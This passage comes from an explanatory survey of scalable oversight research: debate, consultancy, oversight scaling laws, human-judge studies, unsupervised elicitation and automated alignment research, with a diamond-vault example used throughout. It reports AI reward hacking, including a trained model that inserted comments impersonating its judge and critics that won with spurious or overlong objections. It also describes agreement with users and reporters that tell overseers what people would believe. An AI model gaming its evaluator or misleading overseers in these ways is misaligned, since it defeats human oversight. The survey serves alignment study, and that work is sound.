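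| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
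| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions (their false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points) and rejected about as many correct ones as before. For training, endorsing fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to give more of them.

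Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full exchange. The extra computation did not explain the benefit either, at least on the programming problems, where adding a second consultant did not close the gap. An independent check seems to have mattered more than further argument.

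Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who saw only the solution. Critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. Second, the judge had to check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. In the successful pairings, judges who reached the right verdict had usually done their own checking. In the two failures, judges checked less when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

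The experiment can't establish how much each condition matters, because it had only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together. The judges that benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own score. They had largely adopted the critic's opinion, which was useful because the critic was free to give its honest view. This is little evidence about what would happen with a critic whose job is to mislead. The researchers could measure the critic's advantage only because a computer could mark the solutions, which would be impossible for a theft that nobody can detect.

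### How the gap affects oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. In one game, a model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another model inspects the code. In another, a debate, the judge is the overseer.

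They gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill on each side of a game. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

An overseer rated 400 Elo points below its opponent in a game wins about 9% of the time. But a 400-point gap in general ability does not necessarily produce a 400-point gap in a particular game. In debates about common misconceptions, for example, more capable judges did better, but making the debaters more capable hardly improved their success at misleading judges.

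Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to calculate the success of a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to work. With the best number of steps, they estimated the following chances of bridging a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
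| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing a simulated AI escape | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. Debate is the best of the four by a wide margin, but it fails almost half the time, so it would not protect the diamond. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the debated questions did not get harder as the models improved. The better judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments.

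### Training against a weak judge

A system trained to win a judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a way to study this that is cheaper than retraining a model. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then selected the ones that did best with the judge.

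Suppose the judge gives solution A a 90% chance of being right and solution B 70%. After reading the strongest critique of each, it gives A 30% and B 60%. Selection based on the judge's ratings therefore favours A without a critic and B with one.

In programming, choosing the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal proofs in Lean, however, the rebuttal lowered accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques gave no clear improvement over ordinary ones. The main analysis had only 28 questions, so small effects would have been hard to detect. The debaters alone cost about $500 per question.

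Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran full training on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. One model learned both to write a solution, as Alice, and to criticise it, as Bob. A weaker model read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

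Without Bob, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions within the first third of training. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without Bob. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

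This depended on limiting Bob to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

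Another of their tests is closer to the problem of assisted understanding. The researchers trained Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, with access to the correct answers. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when the task was instead to bring the weaker judge to the true verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

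### People as judges

Results with AI judges may not apply to people, who have different knowledge and biases. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested human judges. The table shows how often these judges were right before and after receiving help.

| Study | Form of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
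| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Chat with an AI that was right 75% of the time | 55% | 71% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participants could question them. Both groups became more accurate after debate.

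Consultancy could seriously mislead judges. In 140 sessions, a judge who started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and in about half of them the judge changed their mind. When the consultant argued for the right answer, about three quarters of judges who started out wrong corrected themselves. The judges were evidently responding to the consultant's arguments, but they could not reliably tell good arguments from bad ones.

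In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment, with 507 participants, on scientific and technical topics that few people know well. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant judged one question with two possible answers. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text to quote.

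Debate improved accuracy significantly, but consultancy did not. However, the debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned anything from a debate that they could use on other questions. After a debate about one aspect of a topic, another group answered a question about a different aspect and was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. This test is the part of the study most relevant to imitative generalization, where people must use an explanation on questions it doesn't directly answer.

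Combining judgments helped more. When groups of judges voted after reading the debate, with more confident judges' votes counting for more, they were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before reading it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges responded differently to the same debates. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI judges with human-like personas were more accurate than people, at 78.5%. Results from one kind of judge are therefore weak evidence about how another kind would perform.

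### More confident and still wrong

Recchia and colleagues tested people against the more demanding baseline, open consultancy. In their first study, 192 participants answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They knew that the AI, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. Talking to it helped them, but they did slightly worse than they would have by accepting its original answer every time.

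Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the AI's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a more capable model that gives consistent answers.

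The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also scored 73%, although a group this small gives only a rough comparison.

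Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. In the second part of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims, even if that claim didn't settle the question. For example, someone checking a false account of the vault's camera might confirm that it names the right camera model and then trust the rest.

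As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. The two debate studies with people didn't test this, because both assigned the consultants their positions instead of letting them choose.

Dividing an argument into smaller pieces doesn't necessarily let people judge it reliably. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each person judged only one step of an argument. People detected some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is evidence against relying on untrained people for the small tasks in amplification.

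In Zhang and colleagues' mathematical model, adding checks can make a person more likely to reject a true claim. If a person makes a mistake on 5% of checks and rejects a claim after one failure, a true claim has only about a 60% chance of passing ten independent checks. Fewer checks would let more false claims through. Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure only with AI models in the human role, so the experiments don't measure how often people would make such mistakes.

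### What nobody has measured in these studies

None of these experiments involved an ontology mismatch, because the judge always understood what the question meant. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a participant who doesn't know the history of supersonic flight still knows what an airliner is.

These studies also tested judgments about particular answers, not about a body of knowledge. None of them ran imitative generalization from end to end, which would involve scoring an explanation's prior plausibility, using it to predict known data, and then applying it to questions from a different source. Researchers have tried some of these steps separately. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned from examples, and GEPA searched for useful instructions without having people judge their plausibility.

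A small test could use the dog photos. Non-experts would compare the plausibility of candidate guidebooks and use them to label huskies on snow, while the researchers withheld the correct labels for huskies on grass. The search would run once with the human prior and once without it, and people would label the grass photos using the winning guidebook from each run. If the prior works as Barnes and Christiano hope, the guidebook chosen with it should produce more correct labels. The researchers would also test a network trained directly on the snow photos, to see whether involving people improved on how the network generalizes by itself.

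## What happens when human judgments are wrong

Even with help, people in these experiments often gave wrong answers. The harm from a wrong answer depends on where a scheme uses it. Suppose everybody who works on the vault falsely believes that repeated access to a single location in the computer's memory is always harmless.

### One false belief in three schemes

If people label footage directly, this belief leads them to mark some thefts as safe, and each such label favours the human simulator over the direct translator. But if a labeller accidentally presses the wrong key, nothing in the footage predicts the mistake, so both reporters get that label wrong and neither gains an advantage.

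In imitative generalization, the belief lowers the prior that humans assign to every Z that explains the memory effect. If people consider the true explanation 10,000 times less plausible than one that omits the effect, the true explanation starts the search 9.2 behind in natural log probability. If D contains clips in which the effect visibly disturbs the picture, and the true explanation raises the log probability of each by 0.5, then 19 such clips make up the difference. If D contains no such clips, the search selects the wrong Z, and people assume it is true when answering every later question.

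In a debate, the dispute narrows to one claim that a person judges. A debater who falsely denies that anybody tampered with the camera can steer the argument to the memory question and win there, however good the rest of the opponent's case is. Training debaters to win rewards them for finding questions that the judge gets wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of questions could therefore wrongly decide every debate about this kind of theft.

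### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Suppose each judge is wrong about a question 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five judges is wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 0.04% of the time. But if the judges are wrong because they share a false belief about memory, all 25 give the same wrong answer.

Training can also average out some mistakes. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple rules first. Random mistakes follow no simple rule, so a model may learn the intended behaviour despite them. In earlier experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors. Systematic errors, however, do follow a simple rule. If people often reward answers that agree with them, training will favour the rule "agree with the user" because it fits much of the feedback. A shared belief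 about memory would also produce systematic errors.

### Wrong about an unknown few questions

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to allow for systematic errors in human judgment. It assumes that people may always get certain questions wrong and that nobody knows which ones, but that these make up at most a small fraction, ε, of all questions.

In his version of debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace people's answers to them with any answers he likes. If he can overturn Alice's claim this way, the protocol reports uncertainty. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

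Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change the answers to 100 of them. Alice's claim depends on the majority of 300 answers. If 280 support her, Bob would have to change 130 to remove the majority, so she wins. If 240 support her, he only has to change 90, so the protocol reports uncertainty.

This guarantee depends on which questions are included when measuring the fraction that people get wrong. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters could steer most debates into that 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters reach and measure the fraction among those instead, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

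Bob also cannot list every question he wants to mark. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff decides whether each question is marked, and the developers reset him every time so that his decisions stay consistent. They also test him on random questions to check that he doesn't mark too many. But Cliff must have worked out in advance which errors would matter.

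A commenter asked how an experiment could establish ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts could spend longer on some questions and expose some of the errors. Another was that developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. That would set ε to about the highest value that still allows useful progress, which may be lower than people's real error rate.

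Another objection in the comments is that a specialised question may depend on very few answers. If only 60 of the 10,000 questions concern the memory effect, Bob can change all 60, so Alice cannot win by relying on them. The protocol would then report uncertainty about the kind of theft that ELK is meant to reveal. This is safer than a wrong answer, but the vault's owner would learn little from it.

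### Mistakes in carrying out a check

Zhang and colleagues model a person who questions an AI about a fixed claim. The person runs a series of checks, rejects the claim if any of them fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. Two numbers describe each check:

- **q** is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- **c** is a lower limit on the chance that the person does the check correctly.

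In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person makes a mistake, so its chance of passing is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

One example is a claim that multiplying two matrices A and B gives C. To check it, the person picks a random list t of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times t. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correct product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the AI's C has 5 instead of 3 in the last place. If t is (0, 1), the two results are (1, 3) and (1, 5), which exposes the error. If t is (1, 0), both results are (2, 4), and the person misses the error. A random t exposes any error in C at least half the time, so q is 1/2.

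For matrices with 20 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues assume that c is a little over 99%, which makes 1 − c(1 − q) about 0.504. A false claim then has at most a 0.504⁵, or 3.3%, chance of being accepted after five checks. They also assume that the AI supplies the information a check needs 99% of the time. The table applies their model to reviews with the same total effort. The goal is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

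| Review | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices directly | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only the review with five checks meets both targets. Direct multiplication would catch every error if the person did it perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues assume that people get such a long calculation wrong 6.2% of the time. Nobody has measured these error rates, and direct multiplication would also meet both targets if it were somewhat easier than assumed.

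Random checks are much less useful when an error is confined to one place. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where breaking one is enough to cause a conflict. Checking one requirement at random may have only a 1% chance of finding the problem. If a person does each check correctly 90% of the time, a schedule must pass 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one down to 5%. The lower bound on a good schedule's chance of passing all 332 is practically zero.

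A vault with 100 known weaknesses would pose the same problem. If the thief uses a weakness nobody knows about, there is no complete list to draw checks from, so nobody can calculate a useful q. The limit on human mistakes must also hold for every check, not just on average, even if the AI presents accurate information in a confusing way. If people always misjudge repeated memory access, c is zero for that check. Unlike this model, Irving's can tolerate such a blind spot if it is small enough. Zhang and colleagues state that their protocol does not elicit latent knowledge.

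### Labels that fit together

Other methods ask people for fewer verdicts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which trains a language model on labels that the model itself generates. It starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The method then searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

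α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this counts. Suppose the model has to label equations as true or false. If it sees "3 + 4 = 7" labeled true and "5 + 5 = 8" labeled false, it can easily infer that "5 + 5 = 10" is true. If "5 + 5 = 8" is labeled true instead, the labels no longer follow an obvious rule and are harder to predict.

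The search has four steps:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. If two labels contradict each other, such as two different answers to one sum both marked true, it switches to the best-scoring combination without the contradiction.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually rejects the change, and it becomes stricter as the search goes on.

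The penalty for contradictions also helps prevent a trivial solution in which every example gets the same label, making each label very easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty in a task that involved comparing two responses, the search almost always ended with the same label for every example.

Training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on correct labels for checking mathematics solutions and recognising common misconceptions. When the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. The reward model used for Claude 4 Opus scored it about as highly on average as an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics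 and coding.

ICM can recover from some bad labels. Starting with all the labels wrong lowered accuracy only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them. ICM fails when the right concept isn't salient to the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A more serious problem for ELK is that "what people would believe" is also a coherent concept. A human simulator's labels can be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions, so a high score doesn't show that the labels are true.

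In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this kind of failure. They gave models one correct and one incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, along with a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They also used political statements that a model could sort by truth or by political leaning. Even when the prompt specified a different feature, most methods picked out the one most prominent to the model, which for the political statements was political leaning.

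These tests used a method related to ICM that needs less compute and builds up its labels over several rounds of prompting. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, compared simple methods like this with training on correct labels. Canavan and colleagues report that the method used in these tests produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. Methods trained on easier questions with known answers also did worse on the new tests. Combining the two approaches, or combining several predictors, helped only sometimes.

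Canavan and colleagues also found that the methods did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, as they would if almost every plan for the vault were safe. The methods also did not reliably assign low confidence to questions without a definite answer. The main test of prominent features used a model with only 8 billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the information about the right answers comes from when nobody supplies labels. They show that methods such as ICM look for a set of answers that is jointly likely under a model. They prove that, among methods that favour answers with a short description under some prior, the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the right answers. They argue that the pretrained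 model is the best available approximation to that process.

ICM relies on a neural network's prior, which Christiano wanted to replace with a person's. *Thinking loosely on how different pictures of scalable oversight fit together* (Africa, 2025) suggests that consistency methods can correct isolated errors but would not correct a model whose values were alien throughout. In this picture, human feedback first corrects the model in some areas, and consistency training then spreads those corrections to others.

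People still decide what ICM should look for. They write the question, such as which response is more helpful, harmless and honest, and choose the examples and the rules for contradictions. Wen and colleagues add that people would have to check whether the model interprets these instructions as intended, perhaps with the same oversight methods whose weaknesses ICM is meant to avoid.

### Asking for a better evaluator

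Evaluation-Conditioned Training keeps the flawed feedback but describes its flaws to the model by including, in each training example, a description of the evaluator who gave the feedback. At deployment, developers describe a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope the model behaves as that evaluator would want.

Harris and colleagues tested this on simple addition. A model saw a sum and a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. It earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for accepting one. The value of s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily the user could sway the evaluator. During training, the prompt stated how susceptible the evaluator was. In the final test, it described an evaluator whom nobody could sway.

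The rate of wrongly agreeing with users was 21.6% for training with descriptions and 47.9% for training without them. The rate was 47.6% when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards. However, the method was unreliable, as the model kept its original tendency to agree in three of the nine training runs.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on text written from progressive and conservative viewpoints, with the viewpoint stated, and then asked it for unbiased answers. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the viewpoint was not stated in training. The model had scored 82.0% before it was trained on any of the biased text, so stating the viewpoint prevented only part of the drop.

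Both tests were easier than ELK. In the addition task, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1, so half of the training range rewarded the right behaviour. In the political task, an unbiased answer lies somewhere between the viewpoints in the data. But in ELK, if nobody can detect a theft, every evaluator in the training data gets it wrong. A model asked to satisfy a perfect evaluator might then report either what it knows or what people imagine a perfect evaluator would say, because both behaviours would fit the training data.

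The method depends on how the model represents an ideal evaluator and how it generalizes to that evaluator. It also depends on people describing the real evaluators accurately, and they can't describe flaws they don't know about.

### Assistants whose mistakes reviewers miss

AI-assisted science could also improve people's judgment, but only if they can rely on what the assistants tell them. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI systems do research meant to show that the next AI system is safe, they could seriously mislead people even if they had no hidden goals. The danger arises in tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways.

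If developers train AI assistants on people's approval, only the mistakes that reviewers notice reduce the reward, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. An AI might also invent a flawed measure of success, and every later study that tried to improve results on that measure would inherit the flaw.

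Correct pieces of research can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and a plan is unsafe only if all ten are. If their errors are independent, the chance that the plan is unsafe is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be 10%. Bowkis and colleagues think research done by AIs is especially prone to shared errors, because many of the researchers would be copies of one model.

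Science often corrects its mistakes through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity later led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on this kind of correction, because developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Similarly, the vault's owner could lose the diamond before discovering that an assistant's account of the transistors was wrong.

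In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner respond to wrong human judgments by giving automated researchers problems that benchmarks can score. On each of seven problems, including deception, the best AI method did better than the best proposal from human experts, although the experts could not revise their ideas after seeing results. People still chose the benchmarks, and the paper gives eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a hard-to-supervise task that lacks such an objective measure.

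Dividing research into smaller questions helps only if people can judge the pieces better than the whole. Someone still has to decide, for instance, how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. These studies would be scored on how well another AI could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. This resembles the search for a useful Z, but the predictions are compared with what the original papers concluded, so the new studies could score well while repeating a mistake that all those papers share.
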